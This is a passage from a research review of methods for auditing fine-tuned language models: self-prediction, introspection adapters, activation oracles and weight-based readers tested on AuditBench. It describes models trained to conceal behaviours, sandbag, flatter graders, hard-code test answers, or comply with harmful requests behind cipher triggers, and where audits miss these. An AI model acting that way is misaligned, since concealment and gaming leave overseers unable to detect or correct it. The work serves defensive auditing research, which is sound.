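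This pattern may arise partly because some models' activations share coordinates with the target's, which also matters when subtracting activations. Llama 3.1 70B has longer activation vectors than the target, so Li and colleagues had to train a map from the target's activations to its own. With a randomly initialised map, its correlation on whole activations was only 0.13. The correlation rose to the 0.34 in the table when they first fitted the map to align the two models, so the larger model's poor result was partly due to the map.

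The target also needed less training data. After training on 0.8% of the features, it reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached between 24% and 66% of its own final scores, which were lower. This could help a developer who has few labelled examples of a fault.

Li and colleagues then trained explainer models to predict how Qwen3-8B would behave. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainers had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the new answer would be. A trained copy of Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a trained Llama 3.1 8B. Without training, Qwen got both right only 8.9% of the time, so it needed training to make these predictions well. The experiment included no close relatives of the target.

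### What a close sibling could know

Li and colleagues kept the target fixed and fine-tuned only the explainer, so the "self" that explained Qwen best was already a close relative of Qwen, not an identical copy. Any advantage they measured persisted despite that fine-tuning. Together with the results for the two Llama relatives, this suggests that a sibling could explain a deployed model's internal features almost as well as the model itself could. The same may hold for predicting behaviour, but this is only an inference, because none of these studies trained a deployed model and its sibling on the same evidence about the deployed model's behaviour and compared their predictions.

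Simple arithmetic shows why the answer matters for drift. Suppose a sibling answers yes-or-no questions about the deployed model by simulating itself. Let s be the share of questions on which it predicts its own behaviour correctly, and g the share on which the two models behave the same way. If errors in the two are independent, the sibling's accuracy about the deployed model is

sg + (1 − s)(1 − g)

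With s = 0.85 and g = 0.95, the sibling's accuracy is 0.8075 + 0.0075 = 0.815, or 81.5%, only 3.5 points below the 85% the deployed model would achieve by the same method. An unrelated model with g = 0.60 would reach 57%. The deployed model would therefore show a large self-advantage when tested against an unrelated model but almost none against the sibling.

However, the sibling's errors would fall mainly on prompts where the two models differ, which are the prompts on which the deployed model may have drifted. The sibling would be right on only 15% of these, though training it on the deployed model's answers could correct some of its errors. A developer should therefore score predictions on these prompts separately, since overall accuracy can be high even when the predictions miss the drift completely.

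### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) made this separation in *Introspective Coupling* when they compared a model with its own earlier checkpoint. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt were removed. All the training labels described the model as it was before this training. A penalty kept its ordinary answers close to the original ones, but they still drifted somewhat.

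The trained model's explanations fit its current behaviour better than the behaviour described in the labels. Where the two called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements of people's personal disputes, and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty, the model drifted further and explained its earlier checkpoint's behaviour better than its own.

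In another experiment, some or all of the labels came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The trained Qwen model still explained itself better than it explained Llama, but its accuracy about itself fell from 88% with only Qwen's labels to 69% with only Llama's. A developer with no labels for the deployed model might therefore be able to use a sibling's, which would probably reduce accuracy less than Llama's did because siblings behave more alike than Qwen and Llama do.

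Guo and colleagues also gave two copies of Qwen the same explanation training, and alongside it taught one copy to answer nonsense questions in a particular way, without giving it any explanations for those questions. That copy correctly said how its answers would change on 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on, while its sibling could explain the copy's behaviour only at chance. When the extra training used ordinary material, such as real chatbot conversations, the changed copy again explained itself better than the sibling explained it.

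Of these experiments, this one is the closest to asking a sibling about a drifted model, but it does not meet the standard test's condition of equal evidence. The sibling had never seen how the changed copy answered nonsense questions, so it had no way to know what those answers would be. The result shows that a sibling's self-knowledge becomes an outdated guide to the other model when that model changes. A sibling trained on examples of the new behaviour might do much better.

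### The disagreement in 2026

The evidence for privileged access grew when Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. A separate predictor then guessed how the model would answer a similar case that differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

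gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain would be 0.10/0.30, or 33%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations produced higher gains in all five families tested, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but explanations from other families still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. If a predictor is wrong 30% of the time without an explanation, 4.3 extra points of gain add only 1.3 points of accuracy.

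Some of the advantage may come from the written reasoning that a model produces before answering, which the outside explainers lacked, but not all of it can, because the Gemma 3 models do not produce such reasoning and still had an advantage of 1.7 points. Mayne and colleagues did not test whether a sibling would also fall short, because they excluded explainers from the target's own family. They also found signs that Olmo 3's explanations became more faithful during fine-tuning. An early checkpoint might therefore explain a deployed model poorly because it is worse at explaining in general. Even a model's own explanations need checking, since between 5% and 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

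In May 2026, Singh and colleagues argued that a model explains its own activations better because it already works in the same coordinates, while another model needs a translation. On this view, the advantage that Li and colleagues found comes from the architecture and is not evidence of introspection. Llama 3.1 70B improved with a better map, which supports the argument. The argument applies less directly to the explanations in the study by Mayne and colleagues, who passed only text between models. The architectural explanation is encouraging for a developer, because siblings usually share coordinates and so should share much of the advantage.

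Singh and colleagues also showed that some apparent self-knowledge needs no access to internal states. In earlier experiments, models had learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers predicted these labels about as well or better using only the input words' initial vectors, before the model had processed them. A test of self-prediction should therefore include a predictor that is given only the prompt.

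Karvonen and colleagues reported the clearest negative result in August. Their trained models predicted how prompt edits would affect them no better than other models did. They ran the standard test in both directions with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 23,944 examples for each training run. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the transcript, did about as well as the trained models or slightly better, so most of what they could predict was available from the text.

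Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. Reinforcement learning made models from three open families better at answering questions about their own behaviour, but the improvement did not consistently seem to come from privileged access.

### Do different comparison models explain the conflict?

| Study | What the models predicted or explained | Comparison model | Advantage for the target |
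|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Sampling temperature | Other GPT and Gemini models | None |
| Li and colleagues | Effect of removing a hint | Llama 3.1 8B for a Qwen target | 25.3 points |
| Mayne and colleagues | Reasons for a yes-or-no decision | Models from other families | 1.7 to 4.3 points of gain |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Effects of varied prompt edits | Qwen and Llama, in both directions | None |

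Karvonen and colleagues note that Li and colleagues used the same pair of models, so the choice of comparison model cannot explain the sharpest conflict in the table. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that a model may have to learn the target's general habits before it can add anything from its own internal state. Learning those habits takes few examples with a single kind of hint, but even 23,944 may be too few with varied behaviours.

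The length of the answers may also matter. Li and colleagues asked for a single letter, which a model could compute internally while making its prediction. Karvonen and colleagues asked about behaviour in a full written answer, which a model cannot easily simulate before replying with one word. Self-simulation could therefore help with hints but fail on the broader task. Neither study tested this, but researchers could do so by giving both kinds of question to the same models after the same training.

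The choice may also explain why GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B showed no self-advantage with hints while Qwen3-8B did. Those experiments differed in both models and training. If similarity to the target helps a predictor, tests against other families will overstate how much better a model predicts itself than its siblings can. An unrelated model already matched the target in the broad task, so there is little reason to expect a close sibling to do worse. In the hint task, a sibling might match the target or fall well behind it, depending on how often the two respond differently to the same hint.

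Training a model to predict its own behaviour can change that behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues largely prevented this with a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities on ordinary conversations. The penalty did not improve the predictions, but it would let a developer train a finished model to predict itself with little effect on its normal answers.

### Detecting an injected concept

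A model's ability to notice a disturbance in its own activations is different from its ability to predict its own behaviour. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added vectors representing concepts to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an injected "thought". They sometimes detected the injection, and rarely reported one when there was none.

Singh and colleagues tried this on open models and added a condition in which they told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result, but they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. When they could choose "prompt manipulation" as a separate answer, they still failed to distinguish it from an injection. The models may therefore detect only that something is unusual.

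Even a reliable detector of this kind might miss drift. An injection disturbs a model without changing its weights, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights that the model would use to distinguish normal from abnormal.

### Forecasting the result of a fork

A developer may also want to ask a model how it would behave after further training. Showing the model some of the training data is a poor substitute for training on it. For example, emergent misalignment appears when a model is fine-tuned on bad advice, but not when the same examples are placed in its prompt.

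Researchers have tried to close this gap by training a model on the outcomes of many forks. They collected slightly harmful advice in 100 fields, such as careers and finance, fine-tuned separate copies of a Qwen model on different fields, and recorded how each copy answered questions from other fields. Then they trained the original model to give the same answers as a copy after seeing only a few of that copy's training examples. They kept 50 of the fields out of this training to test the forecasts.

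A judge rated how harmful the predicted and real answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. For a model with 4 billion weights, the forecasts had smaller errors than every alternative except fine-tuning the copy and testing it. One alternative was to use the results of a sibling fine-tuned on a different field. For a model with 0.5 billion weights, the forecasts did worse than the sibling's results, and that model's answers hardly depended on which field it had been trained on.

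The researchers also tried unrelated habits and preferences, such as a person's dream job and how they handle stress. A 14-billion-parameter model predicted fairly well how training on one would affect answers about another. But many of these effects were easy to guess, since a model trained to want to be an artist might well choose creative activities to relieve stress. It is also easy to guess that training on bad career advice would lead to bad financial advice.

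The method would be most useful for warning developers of effects they would not expect. The researchers tried to create such cases, for instance by training models on innocuous details about a historical figure and checking whether they adopted the rest of that person's character. They could not reproduce any surprising effect in models with up to 14 billion weights, so they could not test such forecasts. They also did not train an unrelated model on the same outcomes, so the successful forecasts could reflect general knowledge of how fine-tuning affects models, and a sibling or an outside model might have made them just as well.

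## Training copies to report what fine-tuning changed

A developer who doesn't know what has drifted can't choose which behaviour to ask a model to predict, but can instead ask it an open question, such as whether it has any unusual habits. Most models answer such questions poorly, so researchers have trained related copies to answer them better.

### Self-description without training

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe behaviours they learned only from examples. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) points out that nobody had trained these models to report on themselves.

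Fine-tuned models are unreliable at describing what they have learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights about their behaviour. Fewer than 10% of the answers described what the models had learned, and the larger models did no better. Earlier work cited by Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that models are much worse at describing a behaviour that appears only after a trigger.

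*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests why. Each model described itself consistently across samples, but different models gave similar descriptions, and a model's description predicted other models' behaviour nearly as well as it predicted that model's own. The descriptions may therefore come from a general picture of AI assistants learned from text. Such a description would stay the same when the model drifted.

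### Diff Interpretation Tuning

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what fine-tuning had changed, using a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first made many siblings from one ancestor, each with a chosen behaviour. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these siblings state its behaviour.

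As before, sibling i has weights θ_0 + τ_i, where τ_i is the change from fine-tuning. Let q be the question, y_i the correct description, and A the adapter's change to the weights. Training minimises the average over all siblings of

−ln p(y_i | q; θ_0 + τ_i + A)

and adjusts only A. The ancestor, question and adapter are the same for every sibling, so the model can give each one a different description only by using τ_i.

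In the main test, each of 4,760 siblings had learned to bring up a particular topic only after a trigger. For example, one compared language models to basketball players if the user's message began with a certain code, and otherwise answered normally. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 siblings, then asked the other 100 what topic they had learned, without using the trigger. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. For siblings of Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

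However, the adapter was almost useless on siblings with a different kind of change, a learned news story. It scored 1.25, compared with 4.22 for an adapter trained on such siblings. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to name the three-digit code in the trigger, but these failed all 100 attempts on each of five models. The researchers suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than naming a behaviour, because the model would have to work backwards from its response to the input that causes it. A developer might therefore learn from such an adapter that a fault exists but not when it occurs.

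### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues used the same objective with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a wider range of behaviours. They made 682 siblings in eight categories, including harmless quirks, harmful roles, behaviours with triggers, and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). They call the result of this training an introspection adapter.

One sibling, for instance, adds mistakes when a user asks it to correct spelling. To make such a model, the researchers instruct an existing model to behave this way, collect its answers, and discard any that don't show the behaviour. They fine-tune a copy of the ancestor on the remaining answers, along with ordinary answers to other requests. Then they attach the shared adapter, ask the copy whether it behaves unusually on certain prompts, and train the adapter to make the copy answer, "When asked to fix spelling,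 I introduce additional errors instead." After repeating this with hundreds of siblings, they attach the adapter to a model that wasn't used to train it.

A second stage aims to reduce invented reports. The researchers hold back 10% of the behaviours from the first stage, have the adapter report on models with those behaviours, and score each report from 1 to 10. They then use DPO to raise the probability of reports that score 7 or higher relative to reports that score at least two points lower.

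### Results on models made for other studies

The hardest large test used the 56 AuditBench models, which had been harder to question because they were trained in concealment. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. When Sheshadri and colleagues introduced AuditBench, the most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts. Those tools don't require hundreds of siblings, so a developer may not find a six-point advantage worth the effort unless the adapter will be used on many models.

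The adapter produced at least one correct report on 50 of the 56 models. This figure overstates how useful the adapter is, because a developer would not know which of the many reports was correct. The grading was also lenient. If a model's fault was writing very long answers, a report of "issues with response length" counted as correct. According to the documentation for a related tool, *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, loose paraphrases of the correct answer can inflate AuditBench scores by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.5.

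Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that had undergone covert malicious fine-tuning. These models comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but behave normally on plain text. Another model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs. The reports mentioned the models' willingness to comply with harmful requests but never the cipher that triggers it.

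The third test used the reward-model sycophant, the model with 52 false beliefs about what automated graders reward. It reported 16 of the 52 resulting behaviours with the adapter and two without the adapter. It never reported that its aim was to get high scores from the grader, so a developer would have had a list of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the aim that connected them.

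### Reports of behaviours that aren't there

Shenoy and colleagues warn that the adapter often reports behaviours from its own training set that the model being examined does not have. They tested it on two models from an earlier contest in which ten detection methods had failed to identify sandbagging reliably. The adapter reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from these models, but also in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that do not sandbag.

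One such report is therefore weak evidence. If the developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, the report raises it to

(0.10 × 0.330) / (0.10 × 0.330 + 0.90 × 0.158) = 0.19

or 19%. Collecting more reports from the same model would help less than this calculation suggests, because the false-positive rate may differ between models. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless models of this size to use as a control. The details were also wrong. The reports often described answering a certain kind of question incorrectly unless the prompt contained a password, which was how the sandbagging models in the training set behaved.

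Kutsyk and Zieliński got inconsistent results when they tested a published introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the behaviour. The hit rate was 100% for a model that inserts French phrases after a French cue, but zero for one that switches entirely to French after a rare code. Across all eight models, 59% of answers confidently described a wrong behaviour. One of the eight was a control with no hidden behaviour, and most of its wrong answers were also invented quirks.

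Kutsyk and Zieliński propose a different adapter, trained only on the model under investigation. It uses the average difference between the model's activations on its fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts, and learns to keep that difference active while the model answers questions about itself. The average hit rate rose from 39% to 66%, and wrong descriptions fell to 29% of answers, though the fall was smaller when independent raters judged the answers. These results come from the researchers' comparison of a rival method with their own. Their method also requires the fine-tuning data, which a developer usually has and an outside auditor usually doesn't.

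An introspection adapter can memorise its training siblings. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained one on 520 siblings, and its performance on AuditBench stopped improving after each sibling had appeared about 18 times. They created extra siblings by averaging the weights of existing pairs and combining their descriptions. Because siblings usually share a loss basin, an average of two tends to keep some of each one's behaviour. With these added, the share of correct reports rose by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a final share of only about 20%.

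### Which ancestor to start from

An introspection adapter learns to report what changed after a particular checkpoint. Shenoy and colleagues tested one on a fault that predates that checkpoint. Starting from an AuditBench model, they trained sibling models with other behaviours, trained an adapter on those siblings, and attached it to the AuditBench model itself.

The experiment covered two behaviours, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and writing code that passes tests by hard-coding the answers. When the behaviour came from fine-tuning a clean ancestor, models with an adapter reported it in 22% and 26% of answers. When the ancestor already had the behaviour, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Models without an adapter never reported either behaviour, so those with one kept some ability to report older faults.

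A developer should therefore make the training siblings from a checkpoint saved before the suspected change. If that checkpoint is old, however, the deployed model may differ from it by several stages of training, while each sibling has learned only one or a few behaviours through a small adapter. Boëlle and colleagues expect an introspection adapter trained on siblings made by supervised fine-tuning to have difficulty with models changed by reinforcement learning.

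### Unplanned changes in public models

The siblings in these studies had deliberately planted behaviours, but drift is often a side effect of training. For example, training on customer-support conversations can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues tried to have models report such side effects. They downloaded 213 public fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B. Some were ordinary products, such as translation and medical models, but many came from safety research, including models trained on insecure code.

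They measured the changes by giving each model and its ancestor 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. A judge scored every answer from 1, a complete refusal, to 5, full compliance. The change in category c is the difference between the two average scores:

Δe_c = e_c(fine-tuned model) − e_c(ancestor)

A change of less than 0.08 in either direction counted as "largely unchanged", a change from 0.08 up to 0.60 as "slightly" riskier or safer, and anything larger as "substantially" so. Chance can easily affect these labels in small categories. The political persuasion category has only 20 prompts, so a two-point change in one answer's score moves the average by 0.10, which is enough to change the label.

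The adapter that Yoshida and colleagues designed, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter, treats the ancestor's weights and the fine-tuning change as separate sources of information. Suppose a layer receives the input x. The original weights W_0 produce W_0x, and the fine-tuning adds Δh. A standard introspection adapter, written here as g, sees only the input:

h = W_0x + Δh + g(x)

The delta-aware adapter instead receives both parts separately:

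h = W_0x + g(W_0x, Δh)

This doesn't require running the ancestor separately, but W_0x isn't exactly what the ancestor would have computed, because x has already passed through changed layers.

Yoshida and colleagues trained both adapters on nine categories and most of the models. They then tested the adapters on four new categories, on 21 new models from different uploaders, and on the new categories and new models together. The table shows how often each method correctly classified a model as having become safer, riskier or neither. The probe takes the fine-tuned model's activations as input.

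| What was new in the test | Ancestor | Always the commonest training label | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Models | Gemma | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Categories | Qwen | 43.7% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| Categories | Gemma | 45.0% | 64.7% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| Models and categories | Qwen | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
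| Models and categories | Gemma | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

The delta-aware adapter beat the standard one in every row, but sometimes by very little. For new Gemma models in new categories, it was hardly better than always giving the same answer. The test included only 12 Qwen and nine Gemma models, so a few unusual ones could change the results. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that, given the probe's performance, the adapters have no clear practical advantage on this task.

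Unlike the probe, an adapter can also describe a change in words. When asked for a longer report, models with either adapter did much better than models without one, and the delta-aware adapter did best. But a developer who wants to know whether refusals have weakened can measure this directly with the same 1,523 prompts. The adapter would be most useful for changes that no existing test covers. This study didn't examine such changes because its labels came from existing tests.

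### Activation Oracles and other outside readers

A developer can also have a separate model do the reporting. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models, called oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one example, the suspect model was playing a game in which it had to get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified the game and the secret word from the activations.

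Unlike an introspection adapter, which changes the suspect model while it answers, an oracle leaves the model unchanged. But the oracle can use only the activations that the developer gives it, and these may contain no sign of the fault if it never becomes active on the chosen text. Activation Oracles were among the tools that did worse than introspection adapters on AuditBench.

An oracle's correct answer can also be less informative than it seems, because the oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). As with self-prediction, a sensible control is a model that receives only the text.

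*LoRAcles* describes training a separate language model to take the weight changes from fine-tuning as input. The researchers fine-tuned LoRA adapters on small sets of documents, then trained the model to answer questions about the documents from the adapters' weights. This method achieved the best results yet on AuditBench. It also had some success at naming triggers defined by meaning, a problem related to one that Diff Interpretation Tuning had failed to solve. Like other methods that compare weights, it doesn't need text that activates the fault.

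### Can a drifted model be trusted to describe itself?

Self-reports can mislead because whatever changed the model's behaviour may also have changed its answers about that behaviour. The AuditBench results show that an introspection adapter can sometimes work even on a model trained to conceal a behaviour. But Boëlle and colleagues found that a standard adapter barely helped with one group of AuditBench models, which had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and learned to conceal it through preference training. Adding averaged siblings improved the adapter's performance by only 0.36 percentage points.

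The reports can fail even when the model has no tendency to hide anything. When Kutsyk and Zieliński used different LoRA settings to retrain the model that inserts French phrases, the introspection adapter went from reporting the behaviour almost every time to almost never reporting it. A developer therefore can't assume that a fault is absent just because the adapter doesn't report it.

An outside reader avoids part of this problem because the developer can keep its weights fixed while the deployed model changes. The reader still needs testing after any update. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that developed blind spots for specific concepts after fine-tuning.

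*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looked in models' internal processing for signs that their self-reports were accurate. It compared 32 pairs of adapters, with one adapter in each pair trained to encourage faithful reports and the other to encourage unfaithful ones. On average, the processing behind a decision was more similar to the processing behind the report about it in the faithful models than in the unfaithful ones. This could help a developer judge a report without relying on its content, but the average difference may be too small to classify a single model.

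As with confessions obtained by reducing a weight change, the developer still has to check the deployed model, with the adapter removed, for the reported behaviour. This check would expose a false report but would not reveal a fault that the report left out.

### Introspection or learned decoding?

A correct report might come from knowledge the model already has about itself, or from a rule the adapter has learned for translating weight changes into words. Shenoy and colleagues favour the first explanation. On Qwen3-14B, an adapter that changed a single layer along one direction achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Just adding one fixed vector to the activations multiplied the rate of correct reports by 2.38. A single vector is too simple to contain a translation rule for hundreds of behaviours, so the fine-tuned model must already contain much of the information needed for a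 correct report.

The reports depend on what the model has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński applied their method to five checkpoints of the model that switches to French after a code. The hit rate was at most 8% while the model rarely switched, and rose above 50% once it usually switched. Yoshida and colleagues found more direct evidence in pairs of models where one had become safer and the other riskier. When they replaced one model's fine-tuning contribution, Δh, with the other's, the delta-aware adapter's judgement shifted towards the correct answer for the other model.

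Neither result requires introspection, since a decoder would also respond to changes in the weights. The LoRAcles show that another model can learn to describe a fine-tuning change from the weights alone. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) likewise predicted what LoRA adapters do, and how well they do it, without running the model. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that may make such decoding easier.

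The choice of siblings used to train the adapter can also bias its reports, even when the deployed model stays the same. When Shenoy and colleagues included siblings with benign roles in the training, the average share of correct reports on AuditBench's misaligned models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suggest that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to predict harmful behaviour.

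Introspection in the strict sense requires privileged access, and Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapters show it. Researchers could test for privileged access by training an introspection adapter and an outside reader on the same siblings, then comparing their reports on the same new models. The AuditBench results for LoRAcles don't settle the question because those outside readers learned from different siblings than the adapters did. If the outside reader did as well as the adapter, a developer would have good reason to prefer the reader, since it doesn't rely on the drifted model to produce the answer.
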